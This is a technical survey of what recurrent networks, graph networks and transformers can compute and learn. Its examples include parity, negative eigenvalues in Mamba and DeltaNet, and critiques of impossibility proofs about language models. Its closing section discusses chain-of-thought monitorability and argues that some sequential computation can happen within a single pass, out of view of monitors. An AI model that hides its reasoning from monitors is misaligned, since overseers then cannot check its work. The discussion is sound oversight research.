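In 2019, Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that a transformer that may write any number of intermediate symbols can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision and, as Hahn points out, concerns hard attention and computations that may run far longer than the input. Computing parity with a running bit, however, requires writing only one symbol per input symbol.

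### A state that changes sign

A recurrent network can keep the running bit in its state without writing anything down. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM do this easily, but they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which makes it hard to process many steps in parallel during training. In a linear recurrent network, the new state is a linear function of the old one. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

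h_t = a(x_t) · h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, and a and b are learned functions. Because the update is linear, hardware can combine many steps at once. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for attention it grows with the square of the length.

The network can compute parity with b = 0, a(1) = −1, a(0) = 1 and a starting state of 1. On 1011, the state goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1. A negative final state means an odd number of ones. The state is always 1 or −1, so the method works for strings of any length and rounding causes no errors.

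Most linear recurrent networks cannot use this solution because a always lies between 0 and 1. Sarrof and colleagues examined the models then available in which a depends on the input, including Mamba, Griffin and gated linear attention. All of them compute a with a sigmoid or an exponential function, so it is never negative. One reason to keep it positive is that some models multiply many factors by adding their logarithms, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

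Sarrof and colleagues proved that no such model can recognise parity at every length if it stores numbers to a limited number of binary places. Their proof uses strings of ones, for which a and b are the same at every step. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With limited precision, the state eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, so by the same reasoning its state stops changing too. The final output therefore becomes constant, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

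If a = 1 and b = 1, the state equals the number of ones and grows without limit. The count determines the parity, but the rest of the network would have to compute it. Typical nonlinear functions cannot do this for all counts, much as ReLU units cannot for all degrees. In these models, normalisation also maps the count into a bounded range, where it converges as the count grows.

A negative factor is not enough if it is the same for every symbol. With a = −1 throughout, the state changes sign at every step, so its sign gives the parity of the string's length. Sarrof and colleagues prove that models with a fixed factor fail even if the factor is complex, provided that its angle is a rational number of degrees. Multiplying by such a factor W times, for some whole number W, rotates the state by complete turns. Their proof uses strings made of blocks, each a 1 followed by W − 1 zeros, such as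 10, 1010 and 101010 for a = −1 and W = 2. Each block leaves the direction of the state unchanged, so the network cannot track whether the number of blocks, and therefore of 1s, is even.

They also show that, among the languages a finite-state machine can recognise, models with non-negative, input-dependent factors and limited precision can recognise exactly the star-free ones, which do not require counting modulo any number. One star-free task is to remember the last bit that an instruction said to store. A one-layer Mamba model learned this task without error in about 1,400 training steps, while an earlier study found that transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000. On a set of 27 formal languages, Mamba learned all 11 star-free ones and remained accurate on strings up to twice the training length. It did poorly on the seven finite-state languages that are not star-free.

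### Negative eigenvalues

Many newer networks have a vector or matrix as their state and multiply it by a matrix A(x_t) instead of a number. Whether they can recognise parity then depends on the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends Sarrof and colleagues' theorem to such networks. With finite precision and a fixed number of layers, a network can recognise parity at every length only if some A(x) in at least one layer has a negative or non-real eigenvalue.

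Their proof also uses strings of ones. After k steps, the state depends on powers of the matrix A(1). Each entry of such a power is a sum of terms like c·λᵏ, where λ is an eigenvalue, possibly multiplied by a polynomial in k. If every λ is zero or positive, the fastest-growing term eventually determines whether an entry approaches a limit or leaves the range of representable numbers, and the entry's rounded value becomes constant in both cases. The proof simplifies the arithmetic by computing the matrix products exactly and rounding them afterwards, whereas real hardware rounds at every step.

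DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network that Grazzi and colleagues study closely, uses the matrix

A = I − β·k·kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k a vector of length 1 and β a number between 0 and 1. Both k and β depend on the current symbol. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to k unchanged. Replacing β with 2β changes the range of this eigenvalue from 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. In Mamba, where A is diagonal, replacing each entry s with 2s − 1 has the same effect. Neither change adds parameters or noticeable computing time, and since no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size, the state does not explode.

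When the new eigenvalue is −1, the matrix is a reflection, which can swap two entries of the state. A single DeltaNet layer can therefore follow the five cups if every move swaps two of them. A move that rearranges m cups may need m − 1 swaps, and so a product of m − 1 such matrices. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks with enough layers, and enough of these matrices in each product, can recognise every language that a finite-state machine can. In the worst case, the number of layers their construction needs grows exponentially with the number of the machine's states.

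Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative eigenvalues. On a string of identical symbols, a layer whose matrix has only real eigenvalues eventually alternates between at most two rounded states, but counting modulo 3 needs three. A rotation by 120 degrees would work. Multiplying two reflections can produce this rotation, but multiplying real diagonal matrices cannot, however many the network uses.

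Networks with non-negative eigenvalues can still do some periodic counting if the symbols vary. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves this for strings that repeat "ab" an even number of times. For example, suppose the state is a pair of numbers (x, y). On "a" the network adds y to x, and on "b" it subtracts x from y. Both matrices have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their product has complex ones. Starting from (1, 0), the states after each "ab" are

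(1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)

and then the cycle repeats. Since six is even, the state reveals whether the number of repetitions is even. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem does not forbid this, because it concerns powers of a single matrix. DeltaNet and its relatives cannot use these two matrices, because theirs are symmetric.

### Experiments with the wider range

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The second task is to evaluate bracket-free arithmetic expressions modulo a fixed number.

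| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | – | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

On parity, the change raises both linear networks from chance to a perfect score, as the theory suggests. Only DeltaNet comes close to a perfect score on modular arithmetic, which fits the theorem about diagonal matrices. The transformer's low score on parity may be due to training, since Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that suitable weights exist for a transformer. Grazzi and colleagues, however, write that current architectures cannot solve parity in one pass.

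In the tests with five cups, the networks trained on sequences of 32 moves. When every move was a swap or left the cups alone, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer one with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. With arbitrary rearrangements, no model got whole sequences of even 30 moves right. But when four symbols encoded each rearrangement, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range handled about 200 symbols, or 50 rearrangements.

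Mamba did poorly in every version of this test, with or without negative eigenvalues. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that Mamba solved the task once negative eigenvalues were allowed, which does not match Grazzi and colleagues' own account. Mamba's failure agrees with a theorem that William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal published in 2024. As *M²RNN* summarises it, linear recurrent networks cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects if their matrices are diagonal or do not depend on the input. Networks with non-diagonal matrices that depend on the input can simulate any finite-state machine.

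Precision also affects these results. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state-space models with fixed-width numbers can recognise only languages that a finite-state machine can recognise. With unlimited precision, the models can also count without limit. Parity needs only two states, so a negative factor helps more with this task than extra precision does.

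*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) moves closer to ordinary language modelling by training networks to predict the next symbol in records of interactive Python sessions. DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the values of variables even when the records seldom revealed them, while transformers failed even when the records revealed them often. The paper also finds a limit that negative eigenvalues do not remove. If some updates are random or hidden, the network must maintain probabilities for the possible states and rescale them to sum to 1 after each new piece of evidence, which is not a linear operation on the state.

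### Adoption in language models

The benefit for ordinary text is less clear than for parity. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Training was stable with the wider range, and the models predicted code and mathematics better than the originals but were slightly worse on the validation text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on a set of standard benchmarks was 52.4% with the wider range and 53.1% without it. In Mamba, the wider range made predictions on code and mathematics worse.

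*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used negative eigenvalues in a 7-billion-parameter model. Three quarters of the model's layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the rest use attention. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor α between 0 and 1 to DeltaNet, so the eigenvalue along k becomes α·(1 − 2β). If this eigenvalue is −0.99 instead of −1, the state shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 ones, though its sign is still correct. Tracking parity over long strings therefore requires α to stay very close to 1.

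Olmo Hybrid matched the accuracy of the transformer Olmo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces entire attention layers with recurrent ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can express some problems related to running code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can express alone.

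Merrill and colleagues name Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear as other large hybrids that had kept the original range as of April 2026. The theorem about non-negative eigenvalues covers only networks made entirely of recurrent layers, so it does not show that these three models, which also contain attention layers, cannot express parity.

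## Whether training finds parity when the network can represent it

In Grazzi and colleagues' tests, trained transformers did no better than guessing on parity, although Chiang and Cholak had already written out weights that solve it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the error on the training examples. This process can miss weights that solve the task. Whether it finds them depends on the architecture, the starting weights and whether the network has to discover which inputs matter.

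### Graph networks on larger graphs than in training

No published experiment seems to have trained a GNN on the even-degree query. The closest experiments are by Rosenbluth and colleagues, who tested in 2023 whether networks learn a function better if they can express it on graphs of all sizes. They used two functions from their proofs. In the first, all k leaves of a star hold the same number c, and the centre should output c. In the second, every node starts with the value 1, the centre's k neighbours are all connected to the same c further nodes, and the centre should again output c.

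They trained two-layer networks on the 10,000 graphs with k and c between 1 and 100, then tested them with both numbers up to 1,000. The table gives the relative error, which is the size of the mistake divided by c. A network that always outputs 0 has a relative error of 1.

| Function | Aggregation | Expressible? | Relative error at k = 500 and k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the leaves | mean | yes | below 0.0001 |
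| Number on the leaves | sum | no | about 1 or more |
| Number of further neighbours | sum and mean | yes | about 0.1 |
| Number of further neighbours | sum | no | about 1 or more |

The ranking agrees with the theory, but the theory does not explain why the sum networks did so badly. It only implies that every sum network is inaccurate for some k and c. Sum networks can approximate the mean of bounded values, and c never exceeded 1,000. Some sum network of moderate size would therefore have had a much smaller error on every star in the test, but training on values up to 100 did not produce one.

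The network with both sum and mean aggregation can compute the second function exactly with the right weights, but after training its answers were still off by about 10%. Rosenbluth suggests this is because the first layer has to learn to use the sums and ignore the means, while the second layer has to do the reverse.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* gives conditions under which a small enough loss on a finite training set guarantees accuracy on graphs of every size. The proof requires a measure of distance under which every input, however large, is close to some training example. If the target and the trained network both change slowly with distance, a network that is right on the examples must be nearly right everywhere. Training must therefore penalise weights that let the network's output change too fast.

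Mean and maximum networks can meet these conditions, but ordinary sum networks cannot unless degrees have an upper limit. A sum network can output a node's degree, which is 1, 2, 3 and so on in increasingly large complete graphs. Under any distance for which the degree changes slowly, these graphs are all well apart, so no finite training set comes close to all of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover the query of whether a node's degree is even on graphs of all sizes, even for a sum network with a cosine unit, which can express it. This does not prove that training such a network must fail.

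The paper's experiments tested a task the guarantee covers, the first two or three steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. The networks took minima over neighbours, so the number of neighbours had no direct effect on the aggregate. On one type of random graph, their test score (lower is better) was 0.0035 with 64 nodes and 0.0030 with 1,024. The paper does not prove that gradient descent reliably reaches the small loss the guarantee requires, but gradient descent did well enough in these tests.

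*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) also links errors to varying node degrees. It studies neural networks that predict how quantities at the nodes change over time. When these networks were trained on 64-node graphs, their errors on larger graphs stayed constant or rose slowly if nodes had similar degrees, but rose noticeably if degrees varied widely.

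Training a sum–ReLU network to test for even degree would not push it to work beyond the largest degree in the training data. If that degree is 100, a folding network with seven folds already has zero loss, because it is correct up to degree 128. An eighth fold would double this range, but gradient descent gets no signal to add one.

### Parity of a hidden subset

In learning theory, "learning parity" usually means a harder task than deciding whether a node's degree is even. The input is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity of the bits in a hidden subset. The network must work out from examples which of the 2^d possible subsets it is.

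Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on this task. Such a network can express the parity of any subset. But training became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The reason is that the gradient, which tells training how to change each weight, hardly depends on which subset is the right one. Suppose the network outputs p(x), the right answer h(x) is 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between them. The gradient for a weight w is then the average over all inputs of

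(p(x) − h(x)) · g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with w. The target enters only through the average of h(x) · g(x), the correlation between h and g.

The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. For any function g, the squared correlations with all 2^d parities of d bits add up to the average of g², so a typical one is only 1/2^d of that average. For d = 30, the correlation itself is about 1/32,768 of the typical size of g. Training would have to detect a correlation this small among everything else that affects the gradient.

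This argument applies to every architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help. The examples do contain enough information, because Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, usually succeeds with a little more than d of them when it uses arithmetic modulo 2.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, can learn parities from specially designed starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, call the design contrived because it makes the network simulate a general computer that carries out Gaussian elimination.

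### When only a few bits count

Training does much better if the hidden subset is small. Fifty bits have only 19,600 subsets of three, compared with about 10¹⁵ subsets of any size. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested many kinds of network, including a simplified transformer, on strings of up to 30 bits with hidden subsets of two, three or four bits. With a suitable learning rate, most kinds reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length, with an exponent proportional to the subset's size.

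In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that training makes steady progress before the rise, though this progress does not appear in the accuracy. If training were trying out weights at random until some worked, a few runs would have succeeded unusually early, but they saw no such successes in a million runs of one experiment.

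Suppose, for example, that the input is five bits, each written as 1 or −1, and the target is the parity of the first two. A ReLU unit starts with all its weights equal to 1, so it is active when most of the bits are 1. In the first step, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is three times as large for the weights on the first two bits as for the other three, with the opposite sign. For a relevant bit, this part is the correlation between the unit's activity and the other relevant bit, while for an irrelevant bit it is the weaker correlation between the unit's activity and a parity of three bits. Training can amplify such a difference long before the network's answers improve.

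### When every bit or neighbour counts

Whether a node's degree is even depends on all of its neighbours, so training does not have to find a hidden subset of them. A graph neural network that sums over neighbours can count them before any training.

An ordinary network that reads a string has a separate weight for each bit, so it may have to learn to count. Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, showed how much the starting weights matter for learning the parity of all n bits. From random starting weights, a small network could not fit its training examples, and a large one fitted them but was wrong on nearly half of new strings. But when each hidden unit started with equal weights on all bits, stochastic gradient descent provably learned parity in a number of steps polynomial in n. The same holds for every other yes-or-no function of the number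 of ones.

Their proof also covers training in which only the output weights change. The hidden units, about 4n of them, then receive only the number of ones. In a GNN with the same units in its combination function, they receive the degree instead, so the result carries over. Training can find a sum–ReLU network that decides with few errors whether a degree up to n is even, provided that it starts from suitable weights, with the bends of the ReLU units placed in advance by the designer.

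Later, in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to randomly set the starting weights of a network with one hidden layer. If each hidden weight starts as 1 or −1 at random, the network learns the parity of all d bits perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in d. If the starting weights instead come from a normal distribution, as is common, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

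Starting with weights of 1 or −1 works because each unit's weighted sum then depends only on how many bits differ from their weights, provided the bits are also 1 or −1. Whether that count is even depends on the parity of the string and on the unit's own weights, which are the same for every string, so the count determines the parity. With normally distributed weights, the terms of the sum are unequal, and it no longer gives this count. Abbe and colleagues prove that a little noise in the weights, up to about 1/d, is harmless, while a large enough constant amount makes the relevant gradients exponentially small.

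In 2025, Shoshani and Shamir extended the negative result to any fixed parity over enough bits. The 2017 argument concerned a parity chosen at random, so it did not explain why training also fails on the parity of all bits, where there is no hidden subset of bits to find. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the useful part of the gradient is tiny for almost all normally distributed weights. A network with 102 hidden units can express the parity of 101 bits, but the correlation between that parity and the activity of a single unit is typically below 0.00001 in size if the unit's weights are normally distributed, compared with about 0.04 if they are equal. Gradient descent with a little added noise therefore moves almost at random, and the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity.

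These two negative results concern networks with one hidden layer and particular versions of gradient descent. They do not extend to deciding whether a node's degree is even, because a GNN applies the same weights to every neighbour's vector. If every node starts with the value 1, a random initial weight only rescales the degree.

The network must still fit a function of one variable that rises and falls many times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that training can be slow even on this kind of task. When they trained networks to encode piecewise linear curves, making the networks wider or deeper helped little, but changing the architecture without changing what it could express greatly changed the training time.

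### Sharp solutions in transformers

Transformers can learn parity at a fixed short length, but earlier experiments found that training was difficult and that the solutions did not work on longer strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute both problems to how easily small changes to the weights destroy a solution.

They start from the sensitivity of a function, which is the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. Parity of n bits has sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the parity. Checking whether the first bit is 1 has sensitivity 1, and for checking whether most bits are 1, sensitivity grows only in proportion to √n.

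Attention dilutes the influence of a single bit, so a transformer with bounded weights must rely on layer normalisation to magnify tiny differences. Layer normalisation magnifies them strongly only if the vector being normalised has a very small standard deviation. A slight random change to the weights usually increases that standard deviation, which greatly weakens the magnification.

Hahn and Rofin measure the sharpness of a solution by changing all its weights by a small random amount and taking the average squared change in the output. They prove that for transformers that compute parity, sharpness approaches at least 1 on long strings if the vectors are wide enough, however small the change in the weights. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 would have an average squared error of 1, since the right outputs are 1 and −1. A solution that is right at every length is therefore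 little help if training only comes close to it, because any remaining difference in the weights can cause large errors on long enough strings. The cosine network that stores π as 3.14 has a similar weakness at large degrees.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for three less sensitive functions and hardly rose with length. Hahn and Rofin also followed 39 successful training runs on the parity of 25 bits. The loss fell suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. The researchers had discarded runs that failed to learn, so these measurements don't show how often training found a solution.

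The theorem applies to very long strings and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to those models. They prove that the solutions are sharp, but they do not prove that gradient descent cannot reach them. It is plausible to infer that sharpness makes parity hard to learn, and the experiments support this.

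### Training on intermediate steps

Parity can be easier to learn when the training data includes the steps of the calculation as well as the final answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave an early example in 2017, in which a network saw k pictures of lines, each sloping up or down, and had to report the parity of their slopes. With only the final answer to learn from, training became much slower as k grew and eventually made no progress. The network learned much faster when training also used the correct slope for each picture.

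For transformers, the natural intermediate steps are the running parities from the previous section. Since each step depends on only two bits, its sensitivity does not grow with the string's length. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these bits one at a time. Sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 symbols, ten times as long as those in their main experiments. This agrees with earlier studies in which transformers learned parity well from intermediate steps.

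Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper bound on a trained network's error on new strings. The bound depends on the network's sharpness and the size of its weights. They construct a transformer that computes functions built from a limited number of parities, calculate both quantities for it, and assume that training finds a solution where neither is larger. In their experiments, the learned solutions had weights and sharpness about a hundred times smaller than the constructed ones. They report that the bound for parity grows linearly with string length if the network writes intermediate steps, and exponentially if it does not.

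This is weaker evidence about parity in a single pass than it may seem, because a large upper bound allows a large error but does not prove that one occurs. The bound can also be very loose. For one function built from ten parities of two bits each, on 20-bit strings, the purely mathematical version of the bound guarantees nothing until there are about two billion training examples, although only about a million different 20-bit strings exist. A version that replaces one part of the calculation with measurements needs 8,192 examples.

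### Reading failures and successes

Abbe and colleagues' comparison shows that failed training does not prove a network cannot express a query. The same architecture learns parity perfectly from one kind of random start and stays at chance from another, so a researcher who tried only normally distributed initial weights might wrongly conclude that the network could not express parity. More runs with the same kind of start would not correct the mistake. Barak and colleagues' runs also show that a long period without improvement does not prove that training has stalled.

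Two checks can help narrow down the cause of a failure. If a construction is known, a researcher can insert its weights into the network and test it. If the network then answers correctly, the architecture is not the problem, at least at the tested sizes. A researcher can also look for an invariance by running several networks with random weights on two inputs that have different right answers. On a triangle and a six-cycle, every GNN without a readout gives identical outputs at all nodes, whereas stars with 6 and 7 leaves usually produce different outputs at the centre. Identical outputs for many random weights suggest that training cannot separate the two inputs, though a proof has to cover all weights.

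When training error is high, the network may be too small, or gradient descent may not have found the right weights. When training error is low but the network makes mistakes on larger graphs, training found weights that fit the examples, but the rule they compute does not extend to larger inputs. Rosenbluth and colleagues could observe this second kind of failure only because their test graphs were up to ten times as large as their training graphs in each of the two numbers.

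Success on larger inputs cannot prove uniform expressivity either. The folding network with twenty folds is correct for every degree up to a million, but it wrongly outputs "even" at degree 1,048,577.

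## From a proved limit to a claim about a deployed system

A theorem about an architecture applies to a deployed system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions. Many proofs about transformers concern a single pass through the layers, but current language models usually write intermediate text before they answer, and many can also run programs. Researchers have nevertheless used such proofs to predict that language models will fail at certain tasks, or that hard reasoning must appear in their written output. A limit on what a graph neural network can compute is sometimes useful, because it lets an algorithm check the network's behaviour on all inputs at once.

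### From one layer to a language model

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) study questions that combine two facts. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each mother, then asks for the profession of John's mother. They write in the introduction that language models should answer such questions reliably, and continue, "we prove that they cannot", but their theorem is about a transformer with one layer.

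In that layer, the position that produces the answer takes a weighted average over the prompt with each of its H heads. The sentences about professions contribute d numbers and a total weight to each average, each with p bits, so at most H(d + 1)p bits about the professions reach the position. Because the position does not yet contain the identity of John's mother, those bits would have to encode every mother's profession. A list that assigns one of n professions to each of n people takes n · log₂ n bits. If H(d + 1)p is smaller than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

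For example, a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies to it only for lists of more than about 14,350 people. With 20,000 people, the layer must answer at least 10% of questions wrongly, averaged over all possible lists. A second layer avoids this limit, because the position can look up the mother in the first layer and her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not work for several layers, but they suspect that the weakness remains. They give examples of chatbots answering such questions wrongly. Because language models have dozens of layers, the claim about them depends on those examples and not on the theorem.

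A further theorem allows the single layer to write intermediate text. The task is to apply a function many times in a row, as in "the mother of the mother of the mother of John". The number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). With the constant from the proof, the bound requires the layer in the example to write its first step only when the list has about two billion entries. A model can still solve the task by writing down each intermediate result, which takes one step per application, so the bound does not imply that chain of thought fails.

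Only the last result covers transformers with any fixed number of layers. A computer can simulate one pass over a prompt of length N using memory proportional to log N. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems need more, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If they are right, no transformer can solve these problems in one pass at every size. But a model that writes intermediate text can use it as additional memory, for example to list the points it has reached. Peng and colleagues call such theorems "mere warnings" and say that they apply only beyond an unknown size.

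The same paper says Hahn proved that transformers "cannot recognize simple patterns such as parity". But for transformers with soft attention, the kind language models use, Hahn's theorem limits only how confident they can be.

### Counting operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a broader claim from a simpler premise in *Hallucination Stations*. A transformer performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that takes n³ operations or more, where n is smaller than N.

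The premise is roughly right for a single output token, and no machine can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires. But the model repeats its computation for every token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens already written. A response of 10,000 tokens involves at least 10,000 times as many operations as one token. The argument wrongly applies the limit for one token to the whole response.

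Some of the paper's examples do not support its argument even if we accept its assumptions. One task is to list every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of n, which takes exponential time on any computer because the list is exponentially long. Sikka and Sikka say that a language model also cannot determine how many such strings there are. That number is nᵏ, which can be calculated without listing the strings. For two tokens and strings of length 10, it is 1,024.

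Another example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes a million multiplications for two matrices with 100 rows and 100 columns. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is 400 million. A single pass therefore has far more operations available than the task needs. A model may still get the product wrong, but not because it has too few operations.

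The formal proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that a computer given more time can solve some problems it otherwise could not. The theorem does not show that any particular task on Sikka and Sikka's list is one of those problems.

They also argue that one agent cannot check another's work on such tasks, since checking would take as long as solving. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether C is the product of A and B, an agent can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and it detects a wrong product at least half the time. After twenty repetitions, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s.

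Sikka and Sikka's main example of verification is checking a claim that some route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing that route with every other one means examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and they assume that the verifier isn't allowed to use shortcuts. But an agent that can run programs can use an algorithm from 1962 that finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, which take an ordinary computer seconds. With thousands of cities, the problem can be very hard for any computer, not just for agents.

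Sikka and Sikka say that models that write long chains of reasoning "intuitively" do not escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same complexity as before. That does not prevent a model from solving a task that breaks down into easy steps, as parity does when the model keeps a running bit. Their other reason, that the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks, is sometimes correct. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that can write only 100,000 tokens cannot list them all, though it could write a short program that does.

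Other impossibility proofs take any given program and construct an input on which it fails. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a 2025 reply to such claims, argues that their implications need careful discussion "from practical viewpoints". A proof that such an input exists does not show how often users will encounter one.

### Tests with written steps and with code

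Language models make mistakes in counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many items various models can count exactly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave the right number at almost every length up to 317 items, then its accuracy fell over a narrow range of lengths. The models' limits differed by a factor of about a hundred. They also depended on punctuation. One leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs. A general bound on counting would not explain this effect of punctuation.

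Training also affects performance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) compared Qwen3 models, with and without written reasoning, on twelve tasks, including parity. A 7-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, which the researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, did best on three tasks that combine many small steps and wrote much shorter chains of thought than the Qwen3 models.

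*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) shows the benefit of running code. It tests models on counting structures in diagrams of graphs, such as spanning trees, which connect all the nodes without forming a loop. The study's main model answered 63% of 392 problems correctly when it worked from the diagrams without code, and 93% when it could write and run a program. When it could run code and had text descriptions instead of diagrams, it answered 96% correctly.

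For problems with a known shortcut, 62% of the programs written from diagrams computed a determinant or a related quantity instead of listing every case. The method also changed with problem size: to count sets of edges that share no node, the programs listed all cases on 3 by 3 grids but always stored and reused partial results on grids of 7 by 7 or larger. A bound on what a transformer computes in one pass has little bearing on such a system, because the program does the counting.

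In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a similar gap on puzzles where a model must find the moves that turn one arrangement into another. Across twelve models, accuracy was 76–94% with tools and 17–42% with written reasoning alone. They attribute the failures to an "architectural ceiling".

Guo and colleagues' own theorem about attention does not establish such a ceiling. They estimate that it would allow a single layer of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to distinguish about 2^18,425 states, whereas a puzzle with 16 pieces has only about 2^44 arrangements. They say that the bound is not what limits the models, and instead explain the limit by assuming an error rate that rises with each step. For GPT-4o, this rate starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step.

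| Steps | Chance of no error under this formula | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 10% | below 10% beyond this point |

The match is close, but Guo and colleagues fitted the error rates to the accuracy curve, so the match does not confirm their explanation. They say that rigorously linking the theorem to the error rates is an open problem. If both parts of the error rate were ten times smaller, accuracy would fall to one half at almost 100 steps instead of 22, and the theorem would be unchanged.

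The other evidence for a ceiling is that further training on solutions of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. As with parity, a small gain from one kind of training cannot show that no suitable weights exist. Wrong answers may also come from poor planning, because the puzzles require the model to find the moves as well as keep track of them.

### Does hard reasoning have to be visible?

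The limited depth of transformers may also give people a chance to oversee AI systems, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only through a token that the model writes. So if a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide, some of its intermediate results must pass through the text, where a person or another program can read them. In the paper's subtitle, the researchers call this opportunity "new and fragile".

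The argument is sound for calculations that need a long sequence of steps, but many tasks that look sequential do not need one. In the earlier example of five cups that someone rearranges 1,000 times, a network can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which gives the final arrangement after ten rounds. If each round takes one layer, 20 layers are enough for about a million moves. So even if the conjectured limit on this task holds, a transformer could still do the task in one pass for every sequence of practical length.

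A bound that holds as inputs grow without limit implies that every network with a fixed number of layers fails from some length on. That length can differ between networks, so the bound gives no threshold for tasks of ordinary length. Similarly, whether a problem belongs to a complexity class such as TC⁰ does not depend on any finite set of inputs, because circuits can store the answers for, for example, all strings of up to a million symbols in a table. These results therefore do not predict how much a particular model can do without writing out intermediate steps, and researchers have to measure it.

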